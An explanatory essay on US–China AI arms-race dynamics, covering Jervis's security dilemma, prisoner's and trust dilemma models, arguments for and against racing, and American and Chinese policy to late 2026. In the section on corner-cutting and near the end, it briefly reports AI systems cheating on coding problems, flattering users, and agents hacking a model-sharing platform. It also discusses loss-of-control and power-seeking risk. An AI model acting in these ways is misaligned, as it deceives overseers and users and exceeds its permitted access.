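# AI arms-race dynamics between great powers and the narrowing of states' choices

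## What an arms race is, and how the AI competition stands

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other's progress as a threat to its own security. Observers often call this competition an arms race. Some add that it leaves governments very little choice, because a country that slows its AI industry for safety, or declines to side with either power, will lose out to countries that do neither. Judging that claim is easier with a clear definition of an arms race and of what it would mean for a state to lose a choice.

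An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military power mainly in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. Two neighbours that both spend heavily on weapons are not in an arms race with each other if they are only arming against a third country or replacing equipment they would have replaced anyway. The naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War was an arms race. Germany built a large battle fleet, the British believed it was aimed at them, and both countries kept building warships. Security competition is a broader term for any rivalry in which each state seeks safety by gaining power relative to the other, whether through weapons, alliances or industry.

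### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation of how peaceful states get into an arms race. Jervis, an American political scientist, starts from the fact that no world government exists to enforce promises between states. Each state therefore has to look after its own safety, and many ways of doing so make other states less safe. This is the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but a state that enlarges its navy alarms other countries with coasts. Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German fleet was directed against Britain, but the British tended to forget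 that their own fleet could seize Germany's colonies and trade in any quarrel.

The dilemma is much worse in some periods than in others, and Jervis traced the difference to two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. This depends partly on how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack. If it is less than a dollar, each build-up calls for a smaller one in response, and the race dies down. It also depends on whether striking first beats waiting, given the forces both sides already have. If it does, a crisis can turn into a war that neither government wanted.

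The remaining variable is whether weapons that protect a country look different from weapons that can attack one. A line of forts with fixed guns, for example, cannot invade anybody. If the difference is visible, a state that wants only to defend itself can arm without frightening its neighbours, and it gets some warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons. Diplomats between the world wars spent much time trying to draw this distinction. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought the effort hopeless, because whether a weapon seemed offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Jervis was less pessimistic. He thought that few weapons are good only for attack, but that some are almost purely defensive and many others have an identifiable main use.

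Put together, the two variables give four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | The most dangerous case. Arms races are likely, and states that only want safety behave like aggressors. | The dilemma exists, but rivals can often find levels of arms that leave both secure. |
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look different** | No security dilemma, though aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of an attack. | The safest case. Peaceful states have no reason to buy weapons for attack. |

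Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous case, and that most of history fits a milder one, where offensive and defensive weapons look alike but defence is stronger.

Military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI. The same chips can train a model that schedules deliveries and a model that plans military supply. In a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses look nearly identical from outside. To tell them apart, an inspector would need access to algorithms, training data and plans for use, which would expose commercial and military secrets well beyond the matter under inspection. Nuclear inspections never posed this problem to the same degree, because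 a visit to a power reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Civilian technology can also be converted to military use quickly. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the combatants turned commercially available drones into weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to cut the time for such conversions from months to hours.

They do not think military and civilian AI will always be hard to tell apart, though. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Then military planners moved the missiles into hardened silos in remote places, while the space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, and from the 1970s anyone with a satellite could distinguish them. Governments could make similar choices about military AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware and isolated networks, but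 they would have to do so deliberately. Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attack or defence. The answer determines whether the AI competition resembles Europe before 1914 or the milder and more common kind of arms race.

### Does hostility come from fear or from weakness?

Jervis also described how the security dilemma develops over time. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, summarises this "spiral model" as a process in which states that seek only security fuel competition and damage their political relations. One government arms because it is afraid. Its neighbour sees the arms but not the fear, and responds. The first government knows that it meant no harm, so it takes the response as evidence of bad intentions and arms again. According to Jervis, this process keeps going because states underestimate how threatening they look to others.

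The deterrence model instead assumes a rival that really wants to expand and is looking for an opening. In this model, weakness brings on conflict, and arms and firmness prevent it. The usual example is the 1930s, when British and French leaders believed that skilful conciliation could have avoided the First World War and so were careful not to overreact to German rearmament. Jervis points out that this would have worked well enough if Germany had been content with things as they were.

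The two models recommend opposite policies, and choosing the wrong one is harmful either way. A concession that would calm a frightened rival encourages a greedy one. Under the deterrence model, American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China deny a dangerous competitor something it would misuse. Under the spiral model, Chinese leaders see the limits as an attempt to hold their country down, and put more money into chips of their own. Governments can be both frightened and ambitious, so the evidence rarely settles which model applies. Even Jervis did not apply the spiral model everywhere. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls being astonished to find Jervis arguing that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War.

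### Two games with one difference

Theorists often reduce an arms race to a game in which two rivals each choose to race or hold back. The result depends on how each side ranks the four possible outcomes.

| Rank, for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | We race, they hold back | Both hold back |
| Second | Both hold back | We race, they hold back |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
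| Worst | We hold back, they race | We hold back, they race |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings the best outcome if the rival holds back and avoids the worst if the rival races. So both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Promises of restraint do not help much, because each side has an incentive to break them.

In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing while the other holds back, and races only for fear that the other will. Jervis, like most political scientists, calls this the stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's, while some other writers call it a coordination game. In the story, hunters who stay at their posts will catch a stag and all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Reassurance helps here, since a side that becomes confident of the other's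 restraint has no reason to race. Restraint can still break down if one hunter voices doubts about the others and so gives them a reason to doubt in turn. Governments face a further difficulty, because a leader who sincerely wants restraint cannot bind a successor.

Outsiders can't easily tell which game two rivals are playing, because both games can end with both sides racing, and a government that wants to win alone has good reason to claim that it is only afraid. But some conditions make restraint easier in either game. Jervis lists several: larger gains from mutual restraint, smaller gains from racing alone, a worse outcome when both race, and less harm to the side that holds back while the other cheats. He gives most weight to the last. A state that can safely fall behind for a while can wait to see what its rival does instead of having to guess. When American officials argued over a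 crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, whereas supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Much of the present argument about AI is also about whether a country could safely let a rival lead. Restraint is also easier when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated indefinitely, because racing is then no longer the only rational choice.

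### What it means for a choice to disappear

A feasible option is a course that a state could both take and keep to, given how its rivals, its allies and its own politics would respond. For example, a government with authority over its own companies could order a six-month halt to the training of new AI models. The halt is feasible only if the government would still enforce it in the second month, when foreign laboratories have carried on training and its own companies have won support in the legislature. If the government would predictably give way, the halt was never a feasible option, even though no law prevented it. A course that has become more expensive can still be feasible, since governments often do expensive things.

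In an arms race, the two rivals may lose options such as agreeing to limit dangerous systems or waiting to see what the other side does. Allies and third states may lose the option of staying out of the contest, or of hedging, which means keeping useful ties with both rivals so as not to depend on either. Jervis describes how this kind of freedom shrank in Europe. In 1870 Napoleon III went to war with Prussia, wrongly thinking he had plenty of time to bring in Austria. Other governments concluded that wars would be quick and that they had to secure allies in advance, so peacetime diplomacy lost some of its flexibility. At home, a government may no longer be able to regulate its AI companies or slow them down without opponents accusing it of helping the enemy.

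The three need not move together. Two great powers that can no longer agree on anything may compete for a smaller state's business, which gives that state better offers than before. Fear of a rival can also lead a parliament to pass a law or budget it had blocked for years. And states can lose options for reasons other than rivalry, since company lobbying, cost or technical difficulty can rule out a policy even in a country with no enemies. A convincing case that rivalry narrowed a state's choices therefore has to show that the option existed and that hostility removed it.

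A further distinction is between options that are gone and options that leaders only believe are gone. Jervis found an example in a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson reasoned that Britain would gain if it alone built and be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money, but that was still better than letting Russia build alone. He concluded that Britain should build. He did not mention the possibility that neither country would build, although nothing the Russians had done removed that option.

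The same thing happened on a far larger scale before 1914. Trenches and machine guns had given the defence an overwhelming advantage, so on Jervis's account the European powers were in the safest of the four situations without knowing it. Even Germany, with strong enemies on both sides, could have made itself secure by defending, but its leaders believed that only attacking would make it safe, and they acted on that belief. Jervis thinks ignorance made the 1950s safer, however, because leaders would have felt more pressure to strike first if they had understood how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were.

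Beliefs about AI may matter as much. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A government that expects a rival to gain decisive power from AGI may consider a preventive attack to stop the rival from becoming stronger later, whether or not AGI would really confer such power. A false belief like this can be self-fulfilling, since a state that attacks or arms because of it gives its rival good reason to do the same. Information can correct the belief before that happens, but restoring an option that is truly gone is much harder because it requires changing the rivals' incentives or the balance of power between them.

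### The competition in December 2026

American companies have the strongest AI models, and the best publicly released ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three "frontier champions" with a rotating cast of dozens of Chinese laboratories, each good enough to change what AI costs. Chinese models are some months behind and, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, may fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls, Chinese chips and software that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a stronger one. Even if American companies stay ahead of the best Chinese laboratory, another may soon replace it as their main competitor.

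The American advantage is larger in chips, and it depends on allies and partners. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the most advanced AI processors, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, using machines from the Netherlands and elsewhere. Export controls, the legal limits on selling such chips and machines abroad, work only as long as those governments cooperate. China has the advantage in energy and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Its government is also planning how to use that power through its 15th Five-Year Plan, which centralises control over where companies build data centres, as Osaji (2026) explains in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*.

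Military adoption is the hardest of these to rank, because armed forces keep much of it secret and civilian products can serve as cover. Some of it is public, though. Vaynman and Volpe mention that Lockheed Martin acknowledges the AI capabilities of a long-range anti-ship missile it builds for the United States. The country that leads in models may not lead in weapons. Mueller raises the possibility that Chinese leaders would be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and then use it more effectively.

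President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority, Reuters reported in *Trump aims to boost AI innovation, build platform to harness government data*. In a November 2025 order, which Ballotpedia reproduces in *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump declared that America "is in a race for global technology dominance". A December order from the White House, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), links leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". In *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump also called for the worldwide adoption of American AI, standards and governance models, partly to strengthen ties with allies.

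The American position on regulation is more complicated than the talk of dominance suggests, because security concerns can be a reason for government to do more at home as well as a reason to leave companies alone. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attributes the country's lead to its talent and its refusal to burden the industry with rules. In the same order, Trump accepted that advanced AI raises new national security problems and that federal agencies need to act on them together.

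China's best-known goal is to become a world leader in AI by 2030, a plan that Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls a fixture of nearly every congressional briefing. Several outside analysts think Beijing is also competing in other ways. Osaji describes a strategy of getting as much of the world as possible to use China's cheap, exportable, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, writes that the country is showing it can pursue the most advanced AI while putting AI to work widely in the real economy. This strategy may partly reflect necessity, since a country that cannot buy the best chips has good reason to prefer competing on price and adoption. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the pattern to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy. If those constraints eased, the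 strategy might change.

The term "super intelligence" has also become ambiguous since the autumn. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred name for AI in official documents and communications, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, which nobody has publicly shown to exist. An American official who now speaks of a race for Super Intelligence may therefore just mean a race for better chatbots. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions alone for the time being, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that it gave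 the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition.

It is doubtful that the AI competition as a whole is an arms race. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that scholars tend to reject the label for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy rather than a class of weapon. Some prefer "technology race", though scholars do accept that such a race could contain an arms race in military uses of AI. The words "faster than they otherwise would" raise a second doubt, because much of the building would go on even if the two governments were friends. American companies are competing with each other for customers, and Lin's title refers to the fight among Chinese firms in their home market. Governments' actions respond most clearly to the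 rival: the export controls, the orders about dominance, and the military programmes, about which outsiders know least.

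## The case that states must race, and that a lead widens their choices

Many American officials and some of the people who build AI think the United States has to race. They believe that the international system forces governments to compete, and that a state loses options by falling behind.

The argument begins with the lack of any authority above states, so each government has to consider what happens if its rival breaks an agreement. With most technologies, a country could tolerate being cheated. But advanced AI may bring great military power, and a government can worry about this without being sure of it. It also has no reliable way to check that its rival has stopped training dangerous models. Restraint therefore puts the country's survival at risk. If the rival also holds back, both are safer, but if it cheats, the country that kept its word may never recover. Racing is dangerous too,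 but a country that races keeps some control over the dangers.

As in a trust dilemma, this reasoning works even if neither side is greedy. It depends on how much a state is harmed if it holds back while its rival cheats, the condition to which Jervis gave most weight. Supporters of racing believe that with AI this harm could be total.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the view its best-known form in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent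 AI to get through a century of military research in less than a decade, so a short lead in AI would become a long lead in weapons. He thinks this lead might even let a state disable a rival's nuclear forces, though other analysts dispute that.

### Why not a treaty?

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international treaty on AI safety "fanciful". He points out that American and Soviet negotiators could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each side would still have thousands of warheads, so a government that secretly built more would have gained little. If both had agreed to keep almost no warheads, the same cheating could have been decisive. He thinks an AI treaty would be as fragile as an agreement of that second kind, because a secret crash programme could win a decisive lead within months, and fear of such a programme would be enough to break the treaty.

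Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know what China's leaders intend, but Dodge, a defence researcher, and Hochberg, a physicist and founder of chip companies, think their intentions are clear. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they expect China to sign an agreement and cheat. American law would hold American companies to the terms, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored them. China is also behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it gains from any rule that slows everyone else down.

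They also argue that the usual arms control method of counting and capping weapons does not suit AI, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (They say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as precedents. The German example supports their argument less than they suggest. They acknowledge that other governments knew what Germany was doing and lacked the will to act, so the example is weak evidence about whether inspectors could catch a country cheating on AI.

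Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China the inputs to AI, including chips, the machines that make them, cloud computing and skilled people. They cite estimates that control over these inputs could last five to ten years. Denial has an advantage over a treaty because it doesn't require China's agreement. But it has to be enforced, and they concede that current enforcement is leaky. In Singapore, for example, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted chips. Denial also depends on allies, whom Dodge and Hochberg would put under "focused pressure", so American leaders would be preserving their own options partly by restricting those of friendly governments.

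### What a lead could buy

The claim that a lead widens a country's choices comes, in its current form, from Aschenbrenner, who argues that a lead gives "room to maneuver". He expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. During it, developers may need to stop for six months to make sure their systems are safe, or to move much of their computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be ahead, but Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a two-month lead would almost certainly press on.

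In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the same reasoning to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that democracies with a lead of a year or two could use part of it to learn to examine their models before building much more powerful ones. If the United States and China reached those more powerful models at the same time, he expected any slowdown to be "essentially impossible".

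Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, sets a target of a 12- to 24-month American lead and describes the lead at that time as "at least several months". By that measure, the United States does not yet have the lead that is supposed to allow it to be cautious. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with the Chinese laboratories whose access to chips and American models it wants to restrict.

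How long a pause could last depends on how the follower has been keeping up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a model in which a lead provides time because the follower must first close it, and a follower that relies little on knowledge spreading from the leader closes it faster. Anthropic maintains that Chinese laboratories stay close by smuggling chips, renting restricted ones in data centres abroad, and distilling American models. If Anthropic is right about distillation, the Americans could pause for longer than the gap suggests, since their rivals would have less to copy.

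Some who hold this view also expect a lead to help with diplomacy and peace. Anthropic thinks talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the race view, traces the idea to the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who thought that a great imbalance of power prevents war because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to start a war.

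### Would a government spend its lead?

A lead makes AI safer only if someone gives up part of it by slowing down to address risks. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei himself wrote that he was "quite skeptical" that even companies within democracies would do this, given how much money AI can make. A lead over China does not reduce the competition between American companies. Officials may be no more willing to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

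Amodei replied in 2025 that a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if researchers found truly compelling evidence of danger, and that interpretability was the most likely way to find it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he went further in 2026, calling for compulsory outside testing of the most capable models and a government agency with the power to block them. A rule that binds every American developer would remove their fear of losing to domestic rivals. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-run project prepare procedures for an emergency pause, so that its leaders could abandon the race if they learned that they could not build AGI safely in time.

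These proposals would make a slowdown possible, but someone would still have to order one. Neither Aschenbrenner's essay nor Anthropic's paper specifies how large a lead must be before a government should start to use it up. However large the lead is, opponents of a pause can always point out that pausing will shrink it.

### What would the rival do in the meantime?

China is unlikely to accept a growing American lead without responding. Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", because a country about to lose for good would want to disable the leader's data centres while it still could. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would receive a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in return for accepting rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology.

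The offer might come too late, since China would have most reason to attack while the outcome was still open. Chinese leaders would also have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce against a country with complete military dominance. Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty today because the parties could not rely on each other's promises, and it is hard to see why China should find this one more reliable. The right moment to offer a deal may also never come if the competition has no end. Anthropic thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. If there is no such line, the leader will also have to make up every month it spends on safety.

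China could also respond by building more. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China had a clear path to catching up because its best AI chips gave only two to three times less performance per dollar than Nvidia's, it could build power stations much faster than America, and it could steal American methods from poorly guarded laboratories. Anthropic is more confident of America's lead in chips. It cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Some critics think export controls push China to make better chips of its own. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began. The controls may still have added to that effort, but if the forecast is right, Huawei will remain far behind Nvidia in 2027.

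### Power at home

Aschenbrenner's greatest fear about a Chinese victory is that robotic soldiers and police would obey a single ruler perfectly, so that no coup or popular revolt could succeed. An American government that won the race would have the same machines. He acknowledges that whoever holds such power will be strongly tempted to use it, and hopes that "the wisdom of the Framers" of the American constitution will be protection enough.

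Others who favour staying ahead want firmer limits. According to The Decoder, Amodei has called for a ban on using autonomous weapons inside the country and for tighter limits on mass surveillance. In *Liberty by Design*, Jordan Fisher argues that the United States must remain the dominant power, but that it must also strengthen the checks on its leaders as it automates its military and keep looking for ways to de-escalate. Congress would have to impose such limits on a president who could object that each one slows the country down.

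### The race view in American policy

The race view was official policy by July 2025, when the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) declared that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance". The plan compares this with the space race and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It tells federal agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. The administration also wanted to sell American chips, models and software to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", and to keep advanced computing from adversaries. It planned penalties, such as secondary tariffs, for allies that sold China what American companies could not.

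In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank CNAS, Vivek Chilukuri sees a tension between calling publicly for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies. Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, think the plan lacks a geopolitical perspective and note that it mentions China only twice.

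The plan also shows that a government can believe it must race and still fund safety research. The White House accepted that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It therefore proposed a military research programme on interpretability and control, along with government tests of the most powerful models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These measures make AI both safer and more useful to the armed forces. The plan contains no proposal to use a lead to slow down.

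### Speed as a source of clarity

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, also defends moving quickly, but she is less concerned with who wins. In her chapter of the RAND collection she wrote with colleagues, she argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous approach to AGI, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Progress in AI can't be counted as missiles can, because it is hidden in private code and data. Governments that cannot see their rivals' progress assume the worst, and some may strike before their own position worsens. A faster and more open race would shorten this period.

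Kreps also expects AGI to help leaders forecast how a rival would read a blockade or what sanctions would do to their own economy. If both sides' systems gave similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to misjudge each other. She concedes that the systems could make mistakes and that leaders who trusted them too much could escalate a crisis by accident, so she wants armed forces to test them early.

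Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But both countries had tested atomic bombs before the Korean War and the Cuban crisis. The uncertainty continued after the technology arrived, so it might also continue after AGI arrives.

Openness is also harder to achieve than speed. Kreps recognises that a government which reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and calls this a prisoner's dilemma. She suggests small steps, such as publishing test results and tracking the computing power and energy that developers use. Aschenbrenner instead wants laboratories locked down so tightly that China can learn nothing from them. A government could partly follow both by revealing how capable its models are while keeping its methods secret, but evidence of a large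 lead might frighten a rival more than uncertainty would.

Much also depends on how long the ambiguous period would otherwise last. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to his forecast than to hers. If AGI is only a year or two away, racing can barely shorten the wait, and it leaves governments less time to agree on what to show each other.

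## The case that the race is a trap both sides could leave

Some critics of racing share most of its supporters' beliefs but reach the opposite conclusion. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) adopt two assumptions behind the race view without defending them: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments put their country's survival first. They argue that anyone who holds both assumptions should expect a race to risk war, loss of control of the AI, and the end of liberal democracy at home, and should therefore prefer that nobody race.

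The race could lead to war because an advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it removes that country's ability to retaliate. A country that saw its rival close to gaining such an advantage would have reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this, but none supports racing. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its progress, but the project would need too many buildings, people and too much power to stay secret. Or China might hold off because it thought it could still win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

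Loss of control also looks worse under these assumptions. An AI that could overpower any army would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. AI would also have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive advantage before others caught up. Methods that controlled one model might then fail on a far more capable successor before researchers could develop new ones.

If the developers did keep control, the few people in command of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its enemies, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would make developers work quickly, in secret and without public input.

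Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung also name war and loss of control as dangers in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but they put more weight on the simpler risk that the country that starts a race may lose it. They doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to make a deal with China once it is losing the race, because the United States would have to either intimidate Beijing into accepting American safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses.

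The early nuclear age offers some support for this case. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) notes that the United States alone had the atomic bomb for four years. The arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever before, and President Kennedy put the chance of disaster in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. A supporter of racing could answer that the country survived, and that a Soviet monopoly would have been worse.

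### Cutting corners

There is already some evidence from companies that competition makes AI less safe. In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Around 2023, companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks. Better testing methods could explain part of the change, but then companies should also have been fixing more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes cheated on the problems they were given.

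Nearly all of this comes from commercial rivalry, much of it between American companies, and an agreement with China would not end it. Brundage expects governments to behave the same way, because the disadvantage of being more cautious than other states will "grow intolerable". He accepts that slow procurement, aversion to risk and a strong preference for human control may delay this shift.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that speed also makes safety research less useful. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Much of their work is testing for dangerous behaviour, and a test achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails it.

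Supporters of racing reply that researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe, and that those models can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that many of the dangers need political solutions as well as technical ones. For example, governments would have to keep powerful AI away from people who would misuse it and persuade the loser of a race not to start a war. Better models may help a little with this, but legislatures and diplomats will still need time.

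### How a cautious step comes to look reckless

These pressures can remove a government's choices one at a time. Suppose American officials, unsure of China's plans, speed up their AI programme and make it secret as a precaution. Chinese officials notice the spending and the secrecy, decide that restraint would leave them defenceless, and do the same. A six-month pause that would once have done the Americans little harm now means falling behind a rival whose progress they cannot see. They drop the idea and shorten their safety tests too, which leaves them with less evidence that they need a pause. Scientists in the two countries stop working together on safety. Each decision made sense given the one before it, but by the end anyone who proposes slowing down seems to be risking the country's survival.

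Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race, and may also convince it that mutual restraint is impossible. In 2025, they did not think a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download. Analysts dispute whether China is racing now. If it is not, American officials who say they have no choice but to race may soon provoke China into racing, which would make their claim true.

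Stopping the process may be harder than starting it. Karl Mueller warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that foreign audiences can almost always find words or actions that fit their existing suspicions. Racing hard may make it more difficult for the United States to reassure China, but he does not expect restraint to improve Chinese opinion much.

### What would a country gain by winning alone?

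Leaving the race is much easier for both countries in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the countries are in a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with example payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so a country would need only a little trust in its rival.

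Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma more gradually. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that they think supporters of racing have in mind, then change the payoffs as their argument proceeds.

| Outcome for one country | The race view | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner could dominate | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
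| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers to show only the order in which a country prefers the outcomes, but even that order reveals a weakness in their argument. If a mutual race is more dangerous than first assumed, each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the winner would gain less, racing and holding back are equally good when the rival holds back, but racing is still better when the rival races. The trust dilemma appears only when the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. They justify the increase by arguing that cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and perhaps the risk of war. A sceptic who expects little from cooperation could accept the earlier steps and still want to race.

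The case is stronger if winning the race is itself dangerous. A country that wins but then loses control of its AI has gained nothing, and human extinction would be worse than domination by a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this danger in a footnote but leave it out of their numbers. Katzke and Futerman include it, which is why a country that races alone gets so little in their analysis. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which self-interest also leads countries towards a moratorium. Much therefore depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI, and on whether governments believe in that risk.

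### Governments that are not afraid

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument can hold even if governments do not fear it, since war or a coup could ruin the winner even if its AI obeyed every order. But these other dangers may not deter the leaders who decide whether to race. Those who expect to command a superintelligence might not object to having so much power. Damage to liberal democracy gives Beijing no reason to hold back, although the Communist Party might worry that a laboratory or a group of generals would use a superintelligence against it. A government will fear an attack on its AI programme only if it thinks its rival takes superintelligence seriously.

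Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers underestimate the danger from AI itself. Without concrete evidence, policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though this also makes war less likely. Specialists are more worried. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. More concrete evidence has since appeared, such as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in 2026. The White House proposed research on controlling AI in its 2025 action plan, but Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. They offer much less evidence about Chinese leaders' views on this.

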